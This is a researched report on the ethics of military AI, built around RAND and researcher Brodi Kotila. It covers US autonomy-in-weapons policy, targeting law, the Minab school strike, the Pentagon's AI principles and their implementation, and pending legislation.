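# Brodi Kotila, RAND and the ethics of military artificial intelligence

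## Which RAND work on military AI ethics has Brodi Kotila written?

A search of RAND publications and library records found no report on the ethics of military artificial intelligence (AI) with Brodi Kotila's name on it, though the search was not exhaustive and one may exist. Unless one is found, RAND's views on the subject can be attributed only to the people who signed them, not to Kotila. Kotila is a political scientist and lawyer at RAND, a nonprofit US research organisation that does much of its work for the Department of Defense. Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, to suggest targets and, in some weapons, to find and strike a target with no further human action. The ethics of military AI concerns when these uses are acceptable, how much of a decision to kill must be made by a human, and who is responsible when the decision is wrong.

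The fullest public account of Kotila's career is an undated speaker biography from a conference organiser, IDGA's *Dr. Brodi Kotila*. Kotila has a bachelor's degree from the University of California, Berkeley, and a doctorate from Harvard, both in political science, and a law degree from Yale. She was an intelligence officer in the Navy Reserve. From 2011 to 2014 she was special counsel to the General Counsel of the Department of Defense, its chief lawyer. She also led policy on veterans and military families for the White House Domestic Policy Council, and was chief of staff to the Under Secretary of the Army, the Army's second-ranking civilian. From 2015 to 2017 she was Assistant Secretary for Strategy, Plans, Analysis and Risk at the Department of Homeland Security, where she managed a policy office of 180 people with a budget of about $40 million. She is a senior political scientist at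 RAND, where her work for the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security covers strategic planning, legal and regulatory analysis, disaster response, and military personnel and health.

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012, while Kotila was advising its General Counsel. The subjects that IDGA lists for those years are sexual assault in the military, the end of the ban on openly gay service members, and the role of women in the services. These are only examples, so Kotila may also have worked on the directive, but the list is not evidence of that.

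### Kotila's reports at RAND

Two RAND reports with Kotila as lead author turned up, but neither is about the ethics of AI. *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) is for managers who would have to respond if a cyber incident hit a "National Critical Function", the US government's term for services so vital that their loss would weaken the whole country. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, sponsored the work and asked a RAND-run research centre for a how-to guide and a template for contingency plans. The report, published on 27 June 2022, condenses that guide. Kotila's co-authors were Quentin Hodgson, Benjamin Boudreaux, Ian Mitch, Aaron Clark-Ginsberg, Sale Lilly, Kristin Leuschner and Tom Wingfield.

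Kotila and colleagues advise planners to gather data and survey the threats, set objectives, develop courses of action, draft the plan, and then look for risks to the plan itself. They thought the process as important as the resulting document, because it makes people work out who has authority to do what before an incident that may unfold quickly and have no known cause. They were writing about damaged networks, and their summary doesn't address the use of force. Decisions about AI in war also involve speed and uncertainty, but applying the advice there would be the reader's own inference.

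*Strengthening the Defense Innovation Ecosystem* (Kotila, Drezner and colleagues, April 2023) comes closer. It examines why the Pentagon has trouble adopting commercial technology quickly, and what might help. The other authors were Elizabeth Bartels, Devon Hill, Quentin Hodgson, Shreya Huilgol, Shane Manuel, Michael Simpson and Jonathan Wong. Over two decades the Pentagon had set up several offices to bring in private-sector inventions, including the Defense Innovation Unit and the Air Force's AFWERX, which worked independently, often on similar needs. Kotila and colleagues first reviewed the organisations, legal authorities, requirements, purchasing rules and funding that a new product has to navigate. They then used games to test other ways of arranging the pipeline. They concluded that the Pentagon would do better with policies that reward coordination between the innovation offices and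 the traditional acquisition system.

AI is an obvious candidate for such a pipeline, since commercial firms build so much of it, but the published summary of the 2023 report doesn't mention AI, ethics or a sponsor. The report is about how fast useful technology reaches the military. Whether a particular tool is fit to help choose targets is a separate question, and a person can want faster purchasing and still want strict limits on how the military uses what it buys. The report is therefore poor evidence of how Kotila would balance speed and caution in military AI.

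Other researchers wrote RAND's work on the ethics itself. Forrest Morgan, Benjamin Boudreaux and five others wrote its 223-page report of 2020, and Kotila is not listed among them. Boudreaux is the closest connection between Kotila and this literature because he also worked on the cyber report, but writing about cyber planning together does not show that Kotila shares his views on weapons. More recently, James Black (2025) took up the subject in *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI*, a three-page article he wrote alone for a Royal Air Force publication.

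### The focus-group study

A federal filing, number 202007-0704-015, at first seems to point to further work. It includes a RAND script for opening a focus group on "ethical issues involving how the Department of Defense uses Artificial Intelligence". The sponsor was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's office for speeding up the use of AI. US agencies generally need clearance from the White House budget office before they ask ten or more members of the public the same questions, and they submit the questions with the request.

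In the hour-long discussion, participants were to say which military uses of AI worried or excited them, what would make a software engineer want to work on such projects, whether they thought the government and technology executives were truthful, and what justifies going to war. The script has no question about how much control a person should keep over a weapon or who should answer for an unlawful strike. On responsibility for ethical conduct, it covers only who should make sure that a company behaves well.

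Kotila's name appears in neither the script, which lists no researchers, nor its companion document, RAND's *Data Safeguarding Plan*. The plan gives the study's title as "Exploring the Civil-Military Divide" and its principal investigators as James Ryseff and Eric Landree. It also adds a second funder, the Office of Net Assessment, which made long-range comparisons of military power for the Pentagon. The investigators planned interviews and a survey as well as focus groups. They wanted to learn which military uses of AI technology workers, students and the public considered acceptable, and to help engineers and defence officials understand each other.

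The published result appears to be RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, which matches the filing in title and subject. It reports a survey of software engineers and other technical staff at leading technology companies and defence contractors about their attitudes to the military and their willingness to work on its AI projects. According to a trade-press summary, ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley Over Military Use of AI*, 1,178 people, including alumni of university computer science programmes, took part between December 2020 and April 2021. At least a third of respondents from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI.

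Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology later compared this survey with one of their own in *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*. In both, most technology professionals were comfortable working on defence projects, though their feelings varied with what the product was for. Because the two surveys agree, the finding is fairly solid for its time, but the fieldwork is now more than five years old. The finding concerns what engineers would accept in their own jobs. It cannot show which uses of AI are right, which RAND's researchers did not set out to determine.

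Ryseff and Landree ran the study, and principal investigators normally co-author the resulting report. The filing does not establish the full byline or, because it describes a plan, whether the focus groups ever met. *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* (Voss and Ryseff, 2022) looks like a companion report. It starts from the worry that the Pentagon is badly placed to recruit AI talent now that large software companies earn most of their money outside defence. Nothing found so far ties Kotila to either publication.

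### What a joint byline can show

If a report on military AI with Kotila's name on it did turn up, it would reveal less about what she thinks than one might expect, because of how RAND produces its reports.

A sponsor usually commissions the work and so has a large say in the question. The cyber agency, for example, wanted a guide to contingency planning, which was unlikely to conclude that such planning is a waste of effort. A team then does the research and writes the report. On the page for that 2022 report, RAND promises "rigorous peer review", and RAND (2026) now lists quality assurance, conflict-of-interest screening and openness about funding as its safeguards. These are good reasons to trust the analysis more than a lobbyist's paper, but they do less to address the choice of question, which a reviewer mostly has to accept.

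RAND also prints a standard disclaimer that its publications "do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its research clients and sponsors". This distinguishes the findings from the views of whoever paid for them, but not one author's views from another's. A joint byline is decent evidence that each author was willing to stand behind the whole text, and a lead author probably shaped it more than the eighth-listed author did. But the byline rarely shows who drafted a given recommendation, who argued against it and gave way, or who would have gone further alone. The accurate way to cite such a report is as the joint view of the people who signed it. A signed commentary, testimony to Congress or a solo article such as Black's is a much better guide to one person's opinion.

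The researchers behind RAND's 2020 ethics report did their work from October 2017 to September 2018. The sponsor had the finished text in October 2018, but it was approved for public release only in March 2020. In the preface, the researchers warned that the report did not capture the state of the topic at publication, since new organisations had appeared and officials had already taken steps on many of the problems it discussed.

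The lack of a report is also weak evidence about Kotila's views. Researchers at a sponsored institute write about the projects they get, and Kotila's were on other subjects.

### Two kinds of system and three legal rules

Much of the argument about military AI depends on the distinction between autonomous weapon systems and decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. One example is a drone that circles over an area and dives onto any enemy radar it detects. The person who launches it chooses the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar. A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends targets or actions, while a person makes the decision. For example, it might search video and intercepted calls and list buildings that the enemy seems to be using, which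 an officer then approves or rejects one at a time.

The same image-recognition program could run in an autonomous drone, where its output leads to an attack, or in decision-support software at a headquarters, where its output appears as a line on someone's screen. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares the two kinds of system by what they do, how they affect the decision to use force, and how much of the targeting cycle they cover. That cycle runs from setting objectives, through finding and checking targets, to the strike and damage assessment. Decision-support software can feed into any of these stages, while an autonomous weapon's distinctive role comes near the end.

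For years, autonomous weapons drew most of the public attention to military AI. Decision-support systems face fewer obstacles to deployment, and new international rules for them are less likely. They are also already widely used. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes AI as embedded in intelligence gathering, targeting and logistics across militaries worldwide. Campaigners have widened their scope in response. Human Rights Watch spent more than a decade pressing for meaningful human control over the use of force, mainly in connection with autonomous weapons. It turned to the broader field in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), and has also documented Israel's use of automated digital tools in military operations.

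The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to both kinds of system. It sets international rules for how war may be fought, and three of those rules matter most for targeting.

Under the rule of distinction, parties to a conflict must tell civilians apart from combatants and attack only combatants and military objects. This is the rule where AI has the most obvious promise. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on the technology, reasoned that more accurate target recognition could save civilian lives because misidentification is the leading cause of inadvertent engagements in combat. This argument is strongest for objects with a fixed appearance, such as tanks. It is weaker for people, whose legal status can change with what they are doing. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target but may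 look much the same as a minute before.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. A commander may not flatten a crowded market to destroy one army truck parked beside it. Software can help estimate how many people are in the market, but deciding whether that number is excessive means weighing lives against military advantage, which have no common unit.

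The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm to civilians, warn them where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If a school bus is crossing a bridge that will be just as useful a target in ten minutes, the pilot has to wait. With a decision-support system, it matters how well the officer can check a recommendation before acting on it. With an autonomous weapon, much of the care has to come before launch, and if nobody can recall the weapon, nobody can stop the attack when a bus drives onto the bridge.

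## How much human judgment does lethal force require, and who answers for mistakes?

No report found under Kotila's name deals with targeting, lethal force or accountability for strikes, so the evidence here comes from the Pentagon, other RAND researchers, lawyers and campaigners. US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every strike. Commanders and operators remain legally responsible for an attack however much software they use. In practice it can be hard to hold any individual responsible, because the criminal law of war mostly punishes people who meant to do wrong or knowingly took a grave risk, and a busy officer who trusts a bad recommendation may have done neither.

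### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The phrase about human judgment comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. One of its aims is to make failures rarer and less harmful. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has chosen.

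Before the Pentagon fields such a weapon, testers must show that it works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request the operator's input. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as supervised guns that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

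As the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains, US policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack before it happens. News reports sometimes suggest otherwise. The human judgment that the Pentagon has in mind is about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and a commander can exercise much of it before launch.

The US government explained its choice of the word "appropriate" in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or even every function of one weapon. If twenty missiles are heading for a ship, a sailor who had to approve each shot would probably lose the ship. The government also noted that an operator in the loop who presses a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike exercises little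 judgment, if any.

That is a good argument against a rule that only requires a person to press the button. But the standard is so flexible that an outsider would struggle to show that a given level of judgment was inappropriate. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and does not specify what the person must know.

Other governments use different wording, and The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, lists several examples. Britain's rules call for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states at the UN talks backed "meaningful human control", which sounds stricter, though someone still has to decide what counts as meaningful.

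The directive also has a gap because it covers weapons, and a program that recommends targets to a headquarters is not obviously a weapon, even if bombs follow within minutes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software-driven chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would mean changing the definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a smaller change. It warns that people already use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

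### Is the directive still in force?

The Pentagon's 2023 directive probably still applies, but it is due for replacement. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September. A limited search had found no updated text by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one.

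A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks that a hasty rewrite of the directive would pose to American and allied forces. Gallego asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee had just put the existing standard into its draft of the 2027 defense bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress made the standard law, the Pentagon could not drop it by rewriting its own directive.

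The Pentagon is reorganising to use more of these weapons. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that officials had set a timetable for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

### RAND's 2020 study

RAND's long report on the ethics of military AI, *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), predates all of this and is best read as history. Kotila did not co-author it. Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues wrote it for the Air Force. They interviewed experts, surveyed the American public, and compared military AI in the United States, China and Russia.

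They sorted the risks into ethical, operational and strategic ones. The ethical questions were whether a machine could follow the rules of distinction and proportionality, who would be accountable if it failed, and whether letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity. The operational risks were that systems might be unreliable or that an enemy could hack them. The strategic risk was that AI might make wars more likely or harder to contain.

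The survey found general support for continued investment in military AI. Support depended partly on whether the enemy was using autonomous weapons and whether a system was necessary for self-defence. Morgan and colleagues also found broad agreement that a human must be accountable. They placed that responsibility with commanders, and wanted people involved from a system's development onwards rather than only at the moment of attack.

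They advised preparing the Air Force to win in a world where AI is prominent in every kind of warfare. They also recommended explaining to the public the military's ethical commitments, agreeing on policy with allies, and exploring ways to reduce risk with China and Russia. They correctly predicted that a ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely in the near term.

The report's list of problems is useful, and many of them are still open. Its answer on accountability is less complete. If the commander is responsible, investigators know whom to question first, but not what counts as a fault when the software was usually right.

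### An invented case

Suppose an army headquarters uses a decision-support system that was correct in 95% of tests. During a fast offensive, the system classifies a two-storey building as an enemy command post, based on phone intercepts and drone video, and recommends a strike. A captain reads the summary and approves the strike in eight seconds. It is the captain's fortieth approval of the shift, and the colonel in command has told the staff to keep up the pace. But the enemy officers left the building two days ago and three families have since moved in, and the strike kills eleven civilians.

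The captain was in the loop but exercised very little judgment, by the reasoning of the US government's 2018 paper. That does not settle whether the captain broke the law. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and lawyers assess this by what the person knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. Eight seconds was almost certainly too short if a fresh drone image was two minutes away and nothing was urgent, but it might have been enough if rockets seemed to be coming from the building.

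Even then, a breach of the rule is not automatically a war crime. A prosecutor would generally have to show that the captain meant to hit civilians or, on some readings of the law, consciously ignored a serious risk of doing so. Carelessly trusting a computer does not meet that standard. A US court-martial could still convict the captain of dereliction of duty, a much lesser offence that covers negligence.

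The colonel planned the attacks and set their pace, and so has duties too. If the order made real checking impossible, most of the blame belongs to the colonel. Lawyers might also invoke command responsibility, which makes commanders guilty if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits this case badly because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which the captain may not have done and software cannot do.

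The state is easier to hold responsible. It answers for the conduct of its armed forces, and nobody has to prove what was in the captain's mind to show that it breached the rule of precautions. If the headquarters skipped a feasible check, the state has broken the law and owes reparation. However, civilian deaths alone do not prove a breach. If the staff did everything feasible, the families may have no legal claim and can only hope for a voluntary payment. Even with a good claim, foreign victims of combat have little chance in American courts.

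The developer is the hardest to hold legally responsible. The law of armed conflict mainly binds the parties to a conflict and the people who fight for them, and selling faulty software is not a war crime unless the seller knowingly helps someone commit one. American law also protects military contractors from many lawsuits over design defects. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, this protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about but the government did not. A company that hid a known fault would have a much weaker defense.

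The error rate makes this harder still. If the system is as accurate in the field as it was in testing, about ten of its 200 recommendations will be wrong, and the colonel knows this without knowing which ten. Commanders already accept something similar with human analysts and unguided shells, and the law allows them to act under uncertainty. But if two more minutes per target would catch half of the errors, skipping those minutes looks more like a choice than an accident. It is not settled how far this kind of statistical knowledge makes a person guilty.

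How clearly anyone is responsible depends mostly on who knew what. The colonel may have seen a report that the system confused homes with command posts, or the captain may have noticed laundry on the roof. Without such knowledge, the fault may be spread thinly among an analyst who left a record out of date, an engineer who set a threshold too low, and two officers in a hurry.

### Human Rights Watch and Deptula

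In a review published in February 2023, weeks after the revised directive took effect, Human Rights Watch called the Pentagon's policy an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. It prefers the word "control" to "judgment", because control includes the power to act on a judgment. It objected to the waiver, and to the directive binding only the Department of Defense and not other agencies such as the CIA. The organisation wants a treaty instead. Its 2026 briefing lists the decisions that software now influences: whom to attack, with what force, and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians.

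David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, takes the opposite view, that autonomous weapons can improve compliance with the law. Assaad and Dorsey describe this as a common claim among proponents of military AI, who also expect greater accuracy. There is a reasonable case for it. Frightened and exhausted soldiers shoot at the wrong people, sometimes out of revenge. A machine has no fear of dying, so its designers can have it hold fire until the target is more certain, even though this sometimes means losing the machine.

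Both sides could be right, because Deptula's claim is about how many unlawful deaths occur, while much of Human Rights Watch's is about who controls the killing and answers for it. A weapon that made half as many mistakes as a human pilot could still leave nobody to blame for the mistakes it did make. Some people would accept that, and others think a machine should never take a human life, however few mistakes it makes.

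Deptula's factual claim is plausible when the targets are radars and warships, which often have few civilians nearby, but much less convincing when they are people in a town. No good public record of combat performance exists to settle the matter. Human Rights Watch's strongest point about the directive is that it is only policy, and the order to rewrite it within 90 days showed how little protects it.

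### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Other estimates go as high as 175. By June the United States had not officially admitted causing the deaths, but had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base in Minab.

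The US military used AI in the campaign. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. Maven, which the company Palantir builds, is a decision-support system, so no autonomous weapon chose a school as its target.

Its part in this strike is less clear. The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base. According to Defense One (2026), the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the military's records did not reflect the change. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that people familiar with the matter blamed humans, not AI. It adds that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that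 it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison with older images. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had recorded that the building was a school, but the note went unseen because the systems were not connected.

Later accounts give AI a larger share of the blame. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials named over-reliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staff cuts, so the headline greatly overstates what they said. None of these accounts establishes that Maven first proposed the school as a target, or shows what the person who approved the strike saw on the screen.

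In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. The military has long made terrible targeting errors, and a focus on the software can draw attention away from the institution. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) agrees that AI may not have created the bad intelligence, but warns that such systems amplify existing failures. That seems the better reading of the evidence so far. An outdated record is dangerous in any targeting process, and more so when software moves it towards a strike faster than people can check it.

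The legal question doesn't depend on how much AI contributed to the mistake. Unlike the captain in the invented case, the planners were dealing with a fixed building on the opening day of a war, and the signs that it had changed were years old, so it is hard to argue that a better check was not feasible. Yeung (2026) reported for CNN, in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, that a UN fact-finding mission reached that conclusion in September. Proving a war crime against an individual would still require evidence of what that person knew.

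The Pentagon holds much of that evidence. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had signs almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. More than 120 days later, the administration had released no formal findings. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). No published report had turned up by early December.

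## What has the Pentagon done with its AI ethics principles, and what should it do next?

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and, two years later, wrote a plan of 64 tasks to put them into practice. The principles appear to still be in force, but they are internal policy, not law, and the programme behind them is short of staff and far from finished. No report found under Kotila's name advises the Pentagon on any of this. The most useful next step would probably be to turn each principle into requirements that testers can check, and to employ enough people to do it.

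### What the five principles ask for

The principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the Pentagon's leaders and was then led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Over 15 months, the board held two public listening sessions at universities, consulted more than 100 experts, collected almost 200 pages of public comments and tried out its draft in a classified session. Its *AI Principles*, published in 2019, proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The board meant the principles to cover office software as well as weapons.

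"Responsible" means that people exercise appropriate levels of judgment and remain answerable for how a system is built and used and for its results. A programme office would have to decide who approves the software's recommendations and whether that person has enough time to consider them. In the invented case of the captain who approved a strike in eight seconds, someone should have worked out beforehand how many approvals one officer can properly handle in a shift.

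A system is "equitable" if its makers have taken deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that could harm people. If most of the fighters in the training images are young men in rural clothing, the software may flag farmers as fighters. Testers would need to compare error rates for different groups, because a low overall error rate can hide this bias.

Traceability means being able to reconstruct what happened. The board wanted technical experts to understand how a system works and be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation. After a bad strike, an investigator should be able to find out which phone intercept and which photograph led to the recommendation, and how old each was. At Minab, out-of-date records were part of the problem.

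To be "reliable", a system needs a clearly defined use, and testers must check its safety, security and robustness within that use for as long as it is in service. Software that did well on desert bases would still need testing for use in a crowded port.

Finally, a "governable" system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or the system itself can shut it down if it behaves in unintended ways, such as escalating a fight. A programme therefore needs an off switch, someone with the authority to use it, and a way to notice problems in time.

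The board added twelve recommendations. It wanted the Pentagon to make the principles official, set up a senior steering committee and develop benchmarks that compare AI systems with human performance. It also proposed sorting military uses of AI by risk, so that mature tools for low-risk jobs could spread quickly while more dangerous ones got closer scrutiny. This is sensible, because a program that recommends bombing targets needs stricter checks than one that schedules truck repairs.

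### "Ethics-washing"

The Secretary of Defense adopted the principles on 24 February 2020. The final text calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", adding "care" to the board's wording.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, said in a report carried by PBS, "I worry that the principles are a bit of an ethics-washing project." Ethics-washing means using ethical language to look responsible without changing much. She objected in particular that the word "appropriate" is open to many interpretations. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, replied that the principles were deliberately broad to avoid binding soldiers to specific restrictions that could become outdated.

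Shanahan had a point, because detailed rules written in 2020 for software that scans aerial images would be little help with the AI agents that parts of the Pentagon use now. But a broad principle doesn't constrain anyone until someone writes a more specific rule under it. Shanahan also said that the principles were helping to win back the technology industry, two years after protests by Google's staff led the company to drop out of Project Maven. The principles can serve that purpose and still be good policy, but Suchman's charge would be justified if the Pentagon kept them and did little to apply them.

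### The programme to apply them

In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, reaffirmed the principles in a memo on "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its programme to put them into practice. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, Hicks set out six areas of work: oversight, the trust of the troops who use AI, how the Pentagon develops and buys it, the formal requirements for new systems, cooperation with allies and industry, and training. Hicks also had the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center form a Responsible AI Working Council of colonels and civilians of similar rank. The council was to write a detailed plan, identify the skills the Pentagon needed and suggest changes to how it buys AI.

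The council's plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (June 2022), contains the 64 tasks, which were meant to develop tools and procedures for applying the principles from a system's design onwards. The best account of how the work was divided is *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022, provides the guidance. The armed services and defense agencies carry out most of the tasks and have to find the staff for them. One of their first tasks was to appoint people to lead the work on responsible AI.

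Three offices within the CDAO share its part of the work. The Responsible AI Division's job is to build trust through testing and monitoring, and to streamline rules that slow adoption. A policy branch checks particular uses of AI against existing rules to find gaps, and a capabilities branch plans to collect lessons from across the department. According to the plan, ethics can speed adoption because troops will adopt AI sooner if they trust it.

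### Where the programme stands

By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished, according to *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026), a summary of the audit. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, as *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported. CDAO officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the other seven during a reorganisation. The CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when it moved under the lower-ranking Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

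The Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. While building their own oversight structure during the gap, Air Force officials had trouble getting other parts of the department to share their practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter setting its duties or how often it must meet, so GAO warned that it could lapse again.

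GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025, asking each about one AI project. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the six areas in the Hicks memo. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four had not identified operational risks. But nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies or begun to. The Pentagon had at least 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so ten cases cannot show how common these problems are, but they do confirm that the principles have little effect on some projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the audit.

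Suchman's worry was therefore partly justified. The department completed 35 tasks, so the principles were hardly just publicity. But if it had taken them seriously, it would not have let its main coordinating body stop meeting for more than half a year.

### Do the principles still bind?

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders a new AI strategy, subtitled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" and issued under the Pentagon's newer name, Department of War (2026). One section is meant to clarify responsible AI by replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". As Defense One (2026) reported, Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less objective, and required AI service contracts to allow "any lawful use".

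In the 2020 principles, responsibility mainly meant the duties of the Pentagon's own people. Hegseth's version also bars suppliers from imposing usage policies that limit lawful military applications. The two are compatible in principle, since a contract that permits any lawful use doesn't stop anyone from testing the product properly.

Two other instructions could weaken the principles more. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes Hegseth's instruction to the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy. Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Because the principles rest on a secretary's memo, the board could apparently waive requirements based only on them.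 No example of it doing so turned up.

No order cancelling the principles turned up, and in October 2026 GAO still described responsible AI as the Pentagon's way of implementing them. Officials probably still have to follow them, as they would any other internal policy. But a defense secretary can replace them with a new memo, and the family of someone killed in a strike would almost certainly have no claim in court just because the Pentagon ignored its own principles. The law of armed conflict applies whether or not the principles remain in force.

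Hegseth held firmly to the new line in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In contract talks in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Hegseth answered that only the Pentagon could set such rules and declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. Anthropic challenged the label in court and in October asked a full federal appeals court to rehear the case.

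There is a good argument that an elected government, not a software company, should decide how its armed forces fight. If suppliers can't set limits, the only limits left are the law and whatever the Pentagon imposes on itself, which makes its own principles more important.

### Senate bill S. 4697

Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill on 8 June 2026 that would put the principles into law. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4697, would require AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with both the principles and the 2022 plan "as in effect on January 1, 2025". Because the bill uses the versions in effect on that date, before the current administration took office, a later Pentagon rewrite would not loosen the legal standard. The Pentagon would also have to publish any revision at least 30 days before it took effect.

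The Pentagon would have to name a commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much the AI contributed. The system would have to record its targeting data, its decision logic and its operators' actions in enough detail for later review. A drone that lost its communications link would not be allowed to pick new targets. Senior officials would review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon would have to stop using any existing system that it could not certify as compliant.

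The bill would fill only some of the gaps in the invented case. Good records would help investigators learn what the captain saw. But the bill defines the accountable commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon, who could be a general far removed from the colonel who told the staff to hurry. It also creates no new crime, so prosecutors would still have to prove what someone knew or intended.

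It isn't clear whether the bill would cover targeting software at a headquarters. It covers weapons that use AI to recommend or prioritise targets, but exempts systems that are not weapons and those whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets. Lawyers could argue for years over whether those exemptions apply to a program like Maven. The bill also largely exempts missile defences that must react too fast for a person to approve each shot, provided nobody is likely to be killed or badly hurt.

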